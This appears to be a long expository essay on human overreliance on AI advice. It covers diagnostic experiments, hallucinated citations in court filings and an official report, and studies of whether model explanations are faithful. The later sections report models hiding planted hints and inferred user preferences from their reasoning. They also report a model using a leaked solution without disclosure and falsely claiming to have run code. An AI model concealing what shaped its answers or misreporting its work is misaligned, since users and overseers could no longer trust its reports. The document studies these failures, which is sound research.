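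### Suspending judgement

A physician who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient can order a test or refer him to a specialist, but only if she recognises that she doesn't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to a model changes how often people suspend judgement, meaning that they decline to answer when they don't know enough. In five experiments, 3,132 online participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

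The researchers chose these questions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always gets them wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered them correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one. In some experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the share of questions people declined to answer.

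| Experiment | No payment, without AI | No payment, with AI | Payment, without AI | Payment, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live model | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: participants also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the payment at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice appeared automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

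Without payments, participants who had the model answered 9.2 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5 per cent for those who didn't. Confidence, measured only in experiment 2, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. Payments made people consult the model less often when they had the choice, and made those with its advice somewhat more accurate, but people with the advice still declined to answer far less often than people without it. Under these payment rules, answering makes sense only for people who think they are more likely to be right than wrong. Based on the figures for experiment 3, the average participant with access to the model would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents without it.

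Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's willingness to answer cannot have been sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants did not know that. Someone who has usually found chatbots right about films has some reason to expect another right answer, and if the model were reliable, fewer "I don't know" answers would be an improvement. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether people suspend judgement as rarely when the advice is usually correct. The fall in right answers is harder to justify, because some people must have abandoned an answer they knew, or could have reached, for a wrong one from the model.

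### Learning from a bad record

Participants in these experiments had little chance to find out that their adviser was unreliable. Jones and colleagues gave some people that chance in a study where participants answered 30 two-choice questions, about half of them on physics, and then discussed five of the questions with an assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the assistant to defend the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. They used the fifth to measure how much that record affected the assistant's persuasiveness.

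Participants had four conversations with an assistant that was either consistently helpful or consistently wrong. When they learned the correct answer after each one, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67 per cent of the time in a fifth conversation and the wrong one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference too small to be reliable. The wrong assistant's four earlier errors did little to put people off when nobody told them about the errors. Reliance usually started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. The 48 per cent is not the rate at which people accepted false claims, because the assistant sometimes defended the right answer in the fifth conversation.

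The questions were hard enough that a separate group of students got only 47 per cent right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants therefore had little knowledge to help them spot the assistant's mistakes. A physician should have more, but she often learns the true diagnosis late or never, which makes her situation closer to that of the group without feedback. In another experiment, where participants received feedback, language models persuaded people 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. The human advisers were other participants, so the comparison does not show whether a model would be more persuasive than a senior colleague.

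### Incentives, feedback and second opinions

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also argue against responding to bad advice with uniform scepticism. If a model is right nine times in ten, a doctor who rejected a fifth of its recommendations at random would discard nine sound ones for every bad one. She needs to be more selective, rejecting more of the bad advice while still accepting the good.

Shaw and Nave achieved this to some extent in their third experiment. They paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had solved it. This group rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, 92.2 per cent against 87.6. Even so, they solved only 45.5 per cent of the puzzles when the model was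 wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent when they worked without it. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, though the results of Jones and colleagues suggest that the feedback accounted for much of the improvement.

Physicians have to decide before they get feedback, so Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested giving them signals about the model's accuracy in advance. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases again contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of assessments by three models from different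 families. The group with these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true gain could be trivial or substantial.

Qazi and colleagues describe the signals as a nudge, but the rating also gave doctors new evidence, in effect a second opinion from three other models. A doctor could score higher by following the lights without examining the recommendation more closely. That would still be useful if the lights were right. They are more likely to catch planted errors than real ones, because researchers write planted errors in by hand and another good model has no particular reason to make the same mistake. Models are more likely to share real errors, as the six models tested on financial documents did. The lights would then stay green in some of the cases where the doctor most needed a warning. The overall gain also does not show whether the lights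 led doctors to reject any sound recommendations.

### Planted errors and real ones

An experimenter who plants errors in three cases out of six has decided how often the model is wrong. The results show how people respond to an error once it is there, and the harm in practice also depends on how often real errors occur. Let *g* be the accuracy people gain over working alone when the advice is right, *h* the accuracy they lose when it is wrong, and *e* the share of advice that is wrong. On average the advice helps when

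*e* < *g* ÷ (*g* + *h*)

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, which produced the term "cognitive surrender", accuracy was 25.2 points higher when the model was right (*g*) than when people worked alone, and 14.3 points lower when it was wrong (*h*). By these figures, people would have been better off without the model only if it had been wrong more than about 64 per cent of the time. It was wrong about half the time, and those who could consult it solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles, five points more than those who worked alone.

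The same calculation isn't possible for the physicians in Pakistan because the trial had no unaided group. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the 14-point average gap amounts to about 28 points on each flawed case, which is the sum of *g* and *h*. If right advice adds 14 points and wrong advice removes 14, the doctors gain from any model that errs less than half the time. If right advice adds only 4 points and wrong advice removes 24, they gain only if the model is wrong in fewer than about one case in seven. Both possibilities fit the trial's results, and both treat every lost point as equally serious, although some errors, such as missing a blood clot, are more dangerous than others.

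The formula also assumes that people respond to an error the same way however rare errors are. A doctor who has read fifty good recommendations in a row has less reason to check the next one than a doctor who has just noticed two bad ones. Experiments with many planted errors may therefore underestimate how often people miss rare ones.

A model's real errors may also fall on harder cases than planted errors do. An experimenter can put a mistake into a case that most doctors would get right, whereas a model is more likely to fail on cases that doctors also find hard. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested physicians with a model's own misleading answers on rare blood diseases. After reading them, the physicians often kept their original answer or did worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The size of this effect is very uncertain,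 because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 6 to nearly 5,900. The physicians tended to rate the misleading answers neutrally or poorly, so some of these doctors probably sensed a problem.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) examined real model errors and compared doctors' diagnoses with and without the model's suggestions. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients and chose up to three diagnoses for each. In 140 consultations, they could see suggestions from an assistant built on GPT-4o. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background and its suggestions were hidden, so the researchers could tell how often doctors made the same mistake as the model without being influenced by it. The assistant's maker is among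 the authors' affiliations.

When doctors could see the assistant's main suggestion, it was wrong in 51 consultations, and their first diagnosis matched the error in 56.9 per cent of them. When they could not see it, it was wrong in 47 consultations, and their first diagnosis matched the error in 40.4 per cent. Most of the apparent overreliance was therefore error that doctors would probably have made anyway, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. After adjustment, the right diagnosis was among the doctors' choices in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. The gain was largest in the hardest quarter of cases, at 43.9 percentage points, while in the easiest quarter doctors did 7.7 points worse with the assistant. The researchers defined difficulty by how badly the unaided doctors had done, which exaggerates this contrast, but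 a study that planted errors in easy cases would still mainly measure the assistant's harm.

A study that relies on natural errors needs many more consultations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Spain, researchers would need about 140 wrong suggestions in each group, nearly three times as many as Cusacovich and colleagues had. If the model were wrong in one case out of twenty, that would take around 2,800 consultations per group.

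## Unchecked model output in courts and official reports

An invented court decision is easier to identify than a wrong diagnosis, since anyone can look it up and find nothing. Lawyers, judges and consultants have signed documents containing many such inventions, known as hallucinations. The inquiries that followed show who could have checked these documents and why they didn't.

### From chatbot to signed brief

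The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit over a knee injury on a flight to New York. In January 2023 the airline asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of super search engine. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes how Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue his side, then to provide supporting cases, then to show him more. It generated names, citations and excerpts for six decisions that did not exist.

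Schwartz assumed the model's research was sound. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not open any of the cases. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and assumed the research was sound.

Schwartz could have checked the citation for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the invented cases, in minutes. The citation belongs to an unrelated decision, and he knew of free websites where he could enter it and read the case. He did search for *Varghese* but couldn't find it. He testified that he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access, because it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could make one up. This resembles the commission errors in Skitka's flight experiment, where students followed the aid although their other instruments contradicted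 it. Schwartz later asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist", but this wasn't an independent check because ChatGPT had supplied the case.

Avianca's lawyers told the court on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their filing to Schwartz without reading it. When Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions, Schwartz compiled excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and LoDuca signed and filed them. The two men admitted the truth only in late May. Castel fined them and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, and that the record would look quite different if they had told the truth in March.

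By 2026 few lawyers could claim they had never heard of false AI citations, but some still had not checked for them. In a New York trademark case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the brief's 60 cases did not exist. He then filed two more documents with false citations while the court investigated the first. In February 2026 Judge Failla entered a default judgment against his client, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

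If each lookup takes five minutes, confirming that all 60 cases existed would have taken him five hours, worth $2,000 at an assumed rate of $400 an hour. By the checking rule given earlier, the lookups are worth doing if they prevent a penalty of this size more than about 5 per cent of the time, even ignoring the lost case. But a lawyer who skips them saves the five hours, while much of the loss falls on others. Here the client lost the suit, and the opposing lawyers and the court spent months on the false citations.

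False quotations can also reach a court after a check has caught some in an earlier draft. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk, by his account, caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Anthropic's Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the decisions they came from, and fined him $1,000.

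Large organisations have made the same mistake. The Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a federal judge in April 2026 for about three dozen errors, according to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026). In Britain, a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The precedent apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). People can therefore rely on a model's output without meaning to consult one.

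### Court orders that judges withdrew

Opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look for errors in a brief. The judge's own staff are the first to check an order. A former federal judge told the ABA Journal that clerks commonly write the first draft, which the judge then reviews. In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors.

In New Jersey, a law school intern for Judge Neals used ChatGPT for research on a securities case. Neals (2025) explained that his chambers already prohibited this, but that he had only told staff verbally. His chambers then released an early draft by mistake, before the usual review. He has since put the ban in writing.

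In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. Wingate (2025) explained, much as Neals had, that a clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help write a draft, and that the court had published the draft before anyone had done the normal checks.

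This fits the original order better than its replacement, which Wingate issued after the state's lawyers had complained. Within days, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge's Order Lists Incorrect Parties* (2025) relayed a newspaper's finding that the corrected version still cited a 1974 decision that does not appear to exist. His staff may have fixed the errors the lawyers had listed without rechecking the rest. According to the appeal ruling quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), Wingate then issued a longer-lasting injunction that incorporated the corrected order, including the false citation. In October 2026 the appeal court cancelled the injunction and gave the case to another judge. The court objected to much more than the citation and found that Wingate had misused precedent throughout. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that, in a separate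 case, an Oklahoma state judge admitted that he had used ChatGPT for research and that his order cited two nonexistent cases.

Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and attach a copy of each cited case, printed from the legal database Westlaw. He can tell from the copies whether someone looked up each case, because a case that isn't in Westlaw can't be printed from it, but he can't tell whether anyone read it.

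### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte delivered its report in July 2025, and in August a journalist passed on a welfare academic's complaints about its sources. Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released show that the report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists.

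Deloitte admitted using generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and said this had probably contributed to the errors. The department had approved AI for analysing computer code, but complained in its letter that Deloitte had not told it about these other uses. An author who asks a model to complete a half-remembered reference may not think of this as research, or think the result needs checking. Deloitte (2025) apologised and conceded that staff had not followed its review and oversight processes. The department demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, about 22 per cent of the contract's value.

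Deloitte maintained that the corrections changed none of its findings or recommendations. That may be true, because the main task was to assess a computer system, which does not require citing law books. But if a finding is unaffected when its source turns out not to exist, the source was not supporting it. A reader who took the footnotes as evidence of careful legal research would have given the report too much credit.

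One complaint concerned a real article by Terry Carney, which Deloitte had cited under the wrong title to support a recommendation about how to structure the system. The academic objected that the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Correcting the title would make the footnote look sound, but only someone who had read the article would know whether it supported the recommendation.

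### What a search does not find

The same problem occurs in court. In *Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue*, decided in September 2026, a man representing himself cited some cases with the right names and numbers but misdescribed what the courts had decided. For one ruling, he gave the opposite of the actual outcome, according to National Law Review's *When the Robot Lies*.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives figures from LawDistrict, a company that sorted 3,609 documented errors into three types. The table also lists weak argument, a type that LawDistrict's analysis did not cover.

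| Error | Share of documented errors | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 53% | Looking up the citation |
| Real case misdescribed | 26% | Reading the decision |
| False quotation | 20% | Searching the decision for the words |
| Weak argument from accurate sources | Not counted | Knowing the law on the point |

These shares cover only the errors that people found, and invented cases are far easier to find than misdescribed ones. Suppose courts record half of all invented cases but only one in twenty misdescribed ones. Then 53 recorded invented cases would imply 106 in the filings, and 26 recorded misdescribed cases would imply 520. Misdescribed cases would be about five times as common as invented ones, although they appear about half as often in the record. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so this example shows only how much the recorded shares could differ from the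 true ones.

Weak arguments are even less likely to appear. Castel notes that merely incorrect statements of law are not punishable under the rule he applied. A judge who reads a poor argument usually rejects it and has no reason to ask whether a model wrote it. The client may lose a case that a better argument would have won, without anyone identifying the cause.

### Counts without a total

Most of these figures come from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It generally covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The number of cases fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of the year, with 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace the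 fourth quarter would reach about 200, though recent decisions may take time to enter the database. Charlotin mainly credits better models for the decline and does not regard hallucinations as a major problem.

Other evidence supports his view of the models. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports on an analysis in which researchers tested 20 models from 2024 to 2026 with the prompts that had exposed well-known faults in earlier ones. The newest models almost never cited non-existent academic sources. If models stop inventing sources but still misread real ones, lawyers will find fewer errors by looking up citations, and finding every cited source will be weaker evidence that the argument is sound.

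The database cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with a model. Recorded cases fell by 19 per cent between the first and third quarters. If AI-assisted filings rose by half over the same period, the rate of recorded cases per filing fell by about 46 per cent. Use seems to be growing. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law students working at firms for the summer had used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. But recorded cases could also fall if judges grew tired of mentioning the problem. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many hallucinations go unnoticed, that judges do not mention all those they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings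 are hard to search.

The total is also weaker evidence about experts than it seems, because people representing themselves accounted for 60 per cent of the US cases, according to LawDistrict. Many of them had no legal training to help them question the model's answer.

Researchers can calculate the rate of fabricated references in scientific papers because they can count all the references. A team led by Maxim Topaz checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and flagged 4,046 as fabricated, or about one in 24,000 (The Decoder, *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*). The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in a wider set of papers and estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone, at least one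 in 760 of the references audited. The two audits covered different papers and probably used different tests for fabrication, so the rate is still very uncertain even though the total number of references is known.

### What the rules require

In US federal courts, anyone who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal claims rest on existing law or a reasonable argument for changing it. Failla held in *Flycatcher* that submitting cases without reading them breaks this rule, however the lawyer found them. Some courts have added explicit duties. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a 2026 change to one set of court rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately.

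The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies the profession's model rules to lawyers' use of generative AI. It allows the amount of checking to vary with the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool's summaries on a sample of contracts and found them accurate need not reread the full set. The opinion is stricter about court filings, for which lawyers should review both the citations and the analysis and correct misleading arguments. It is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules.

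Interim guidance from July 2025 recommends that judges and their staff independently verify everything a model produces, and warns them against delegating decisions to it (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025). The Administrative Office acknowledged that it does not systematically track court action over AI-related errors at the national level.

A lawyer can meet the duty to look up citations in an afternoon, but reading the decisions takes longer. At half an hour each, the 60 cases in the *Flycatcher* brief would take 30 hours, or $12,000 at the rate assumed earlier. The lawyer might need to read only the relevant passages of most of them, but a fair part of the time the model appears to save still comes from skipping work the rules require. Specialist legal tools reduce this work but don't eliminate it. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found that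 such tools hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time, though models have improved since.

A 2016 United States law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. If software does not meet these conditions, the Food and Drug Administration can regulate it as a device. In guidance it revised in January 2026, the agency asks developers to describe in plain language the software's logic, the data it is based on and how well it performed in testing.

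Whether a clinician can do this with a language model depends on what counts as the basis. If the basis is the evidence for the recommendation, she can open the cited guideline, compare it with the patient's test results and judge whether they support the advice. She can't do this if the basis is the computation that produced the recommendation, because nobody could review that in the time she has. The 2022 version of the guidance excluded software for urgent decisions from the exemption because clinicians would be unlikely to have time to review its advice properly.

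Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. High-risk uses include helping a judge to research and interpret the law, but a lawyer's use of a general chatbot would not normally count. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as courts, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

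Awareness may not be enough, since training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from planted errors.

### Responsibility without control

Critics of such rules argue that a duty to review can give the public someone to blame without improving the decision. Suppose a hospital gives a doctor two minutes to approve each of a model's recommendations, when a proper check takes fifteen. She will approve most of them unread, and when one harms a patient, she will be held responsible because she signed off on it. The hospital set the workload and the developer built the model, but both can point out that a human was in charge. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people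 are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies help to justify the use of faulty systems.

The objection is weak for invented citations. LoDuca had the time, the skill and free tools, and a lookup would have shown whether the cases existed. Holding the signer responsible also gives someone a reason to improve the process, as Wingate did with his printed cases. Without that responsibility, a lawyer could blame the software, and the client would have nobody to hold to account. It is less clear how much penalties deter, since recorded cases kept increasing for years after *Mata*, and Charlotin attributes the recent fall mainly to better models.

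The objection has more force for misread sources and weak analysis, because finding them takes hours and sometimes more knowledge than the reviewer has. Green would require an institution to justify its use of an algorithm and show that the proposed form of human oversight works before relying on either. A law firm or hospital could test its oversight by planting known errors in a sample of drafts and counting how many its reviewers catch. If a law firm's reviewers caught 19 of 20 invented cases but only 4 of 20 misdescribed ones, the firm could reasonably hold them responsible for invented cases that got through. Because they missed most of the misdescribed cases, it would have to give them more time, find reviewers who know the subject better, or stop using the model for that work.

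## What a model's explanation shows about the analysis behind it

A reviewer who has no time to redo a model's work may read its explanation and approve the answer if the reasoning looks sound. The safety of this shortcut depends on how accurately the explanation describes the analysis behind the answer.

Suppose a model suggests that a patient has a blood clot in the lung and gives his swollen calf as the reason. The physician might read this as a record of how the model reached its answer, which would mean the swelling affected the output. She might read it as an argument, which she can check by examining the calf and considering how much the swelling raises the chance of a clot. The model might also have generated it to support an answer it would have given anyway, perhaps because the referral letter mentioned a suspected clot. In that case, the argument could still be good, but she would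 be wrong to expect the model to detect a clot in the next patient with a swollen calf if his letter doesn't mention one.

A model generates its explanation in the same way as any other text, without consulting a log of its own computation. Many current models also produce a reasoning trace, the text that comes before the final answer. The trace is better evidence of how the model reached its answer, because the model computes the answer partly from it. But the trace can still omit something that influenced the answer, or include steps that made no difference. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the answer.

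### Planting a hint

The cause of a model's answer is usually unknown, so researchers introduce one and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If the model switched to C, the study treated the hint as the cause. For a chemistry question, a reasoning trace that justified C with chemistry and didn't mention the professor counted as unfaithful.

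The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that suggested answers and similar cues could change a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test models that produce reasoning traces. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

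Young ran the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, and collected 10,276 answers that had switched to the hinted option. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. Across types of hint, it ranged from 35.5 per cent, when the model was told that it had chosen the wrong option in an earlier conversation, to 79.4 per cent, when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

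These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic study, probably because his hints were blunter and his marking more lenient. The model may also have changed between the two tests. When he marked the same answers by a second method, the average across all 12 models rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. The tests show that traces often omit a real influence, but they don't give a rate that a physician or lawyer could apply to her own work.

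AI assistants in an office pick up cues from more than the user's question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models material that revealed a user's preference, such as a political leaning. The material appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool the model had apparently called. It either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from raw emails, notes or browsing history. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning traces for answers that matched the preference recorded a decision to tailor them.

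All 15 models, including the large DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, recorded this decision less often when the preference came through a tool rather than the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. Some answers may have matched the preference by chance, since picking one of two sides at random would produce a match half the time. But chance matches should be about as common whichever way the preference arrives, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. A law firm's assistant that has read a partner's emails could therefore produce an opinion that favours the partner's view, with nothing in the trace to show it.

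Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, applied the test to medicine using 100 exam questions and three commercial models. Without hints, the models answered 86 to 92 per cent correctly. When the question included a line naming a wrong option as correct, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85 per cent. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. The hint was crude, and a model might reasonably defer to a user who claims to know the answer, but failing to mention the hint still matters. If a physician types that she suspects a muscle strain, a model could repeat her suspicion with medical reasons added, and she could mistake this for a second opinion.

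### From the trace to the screen

A user who sees only the final answer learns even less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer, and searched the trace and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint. In 55.4 per cent of cases, the trace mentioned the hint but the answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4 per cent, and neither did in 11.8 per cent. The search probably exaggerates the gap between trace and answer, because words such as "pattern" or "source" can appear for other reasons, especially in a trace thousands of words long. The models also differed widely. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned a hint, although 93 per cent of its traces did. When Qwen3.5-27B mentioned a hint in its trace, it usually mentioned it in its answer too.

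Young could read the traces because these models expose them. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show users what appear to be summaries. Like traces, summaries can leave things out. If traces mentioned an influence 80 per cent of the time, and summaries kept 80 per cent of those mentions, the reader would see it mentioned in 64 per cent of cases. When a summary doesn't mention an influence, the reader cannot tell whether the trace omitted it or the summary dropped it.

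A model's final message can also misreport what the model did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes coding tasks in which the files already contained the solution. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1 per cent of the time, though the sample was small. In another session, an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy won decisively "in my runs", although it could not run code in that session. A reader can catch a false claim like this by asking for the test output.

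Anthropic also used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. In some transcripts, these descriptions suggested that the model had settled on a harmful action before it began to reason about whether to take it. If so, the reasoning only justified a decision the model had already made. But the descriptions are themselves generated text, and it is unclear how reliable they are. When Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the same type of tool in *Would this change your answer?*, the agent became no better at predicting how a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

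### Changing the facts

Karvonen and colleagues looked for odd answers to ordinary requests, with no planted hints, and then edited the prompts until they found the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was asked to explain a short program with a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers labelled "max" and "min". For the inputs 10 and 2, Gemma's explanation gave the function's range as 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed the labels "a" and "b". The labels had caused the error, and a reader could not have learned this from any arithmetic written beside the answer.

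The same approach can test the reasons in a medical explanation. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (*Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, 2026) had six mostly small or older models answer 150 medical exam questions and list the findings behind each answer. They then deleted each finding from the question in turn and asked again. Only 23.3 per cent of the deletions changed the answer. In a similar test by Afolabi and colleagues, about 10 per cent did.

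Despite these results, the model may have used the other findings. Suppose a patient has a swollen calf, recent surgery and sudden breathlessness, and any two of these are enough to suggest a clot. Deleting any one would leave the answer unchanged, so all three would count as unused even if the model had used every one. This could also explain why correct answers did worse on the test than incorrect ones (21 per cent against 40), since easy cases often contain more evidence than is necessary for the diagnosis.

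Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models agreed on 81 per cent of answers but shared only about 9 per cent of the concepts they cited. They warn that two models can agree on an answer without supporting each other's reasoning. However, when they asked a single model the same question repeatedly, its lists of concepts overlapped by only 3 to 14 per cent, so much of the difference between models may come from wording that changes from one run to the next.

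A physician can run a small version of this test. She can delete the swollen calf from her description, ask again in a new conversation, and repeat this a few times because the output varies. If the model still ranks a clot first, she can also delete the surgery. After several minutes, she will know more about what the answer depends on than she could have learned from the explanation.

### Analysis that reads well and is unsound

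A model's explanation can accurately describe its analysis even when that analysis is bad, and correct use of technical terms is a poor guide to whether the analysis is sound. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, reports that the models tested usually defined a concept correctly but then often failed to apply it. In one example, GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed an ABAB poem with a word that did not rhyme.

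Examiners can test a student with a few questions because people who define an idea well can usually use it, and those who misunderstand it tend to do so in familiar ways. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the same questions are good evidence about a model only if its misunderstandings resemble people's. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. The argument still applies to a physician or lawyer who takes a model's well-phrased definition as a sign of competence, as she might with a junior colleague's.

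The following invented paragraph has a fault of this kind. A hospital wants to send nurses to visit the patients most likely to be back on a ward within 30 days of going home, and a model reports:

> Patients with heart failure who lived alone had a readmission rate of 16 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for other patients. The predictions remained accurate on records held back for testing. We therefore recommend prioritising the other patients for nurse visits, because their risk is higher.

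The figures are correct and the conclusion appears to follow. But the hospital already sends nurses to most heart-failure patients who live alone. Of 1,000 such patients, 800 had visits and 10 per cent of them came back, while 200 had none and 40 per cent came back. The recorded rate mixes the two groups:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%

The other patients' 20 per cent readmission rate is a rate without visits. The hospital needs to know who would be readmitted without a visit, and without one, the heart-failure patients are twice as likely as the others to be readmitted. If the hospital followed the advice and stopped visiting them, their readmissions could rise from 160 to about 400. The accuracy test doesn't reveal this fault because the held-back records also reflect the past visits.

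One fix is to use only patients who had no visit. This works if the 200 unvisited patients resemble the 800 visited ones in every factor that affects readmission but isn't in the records. If nurses had skipped the healthier patients, even 40 per cent would be too low.

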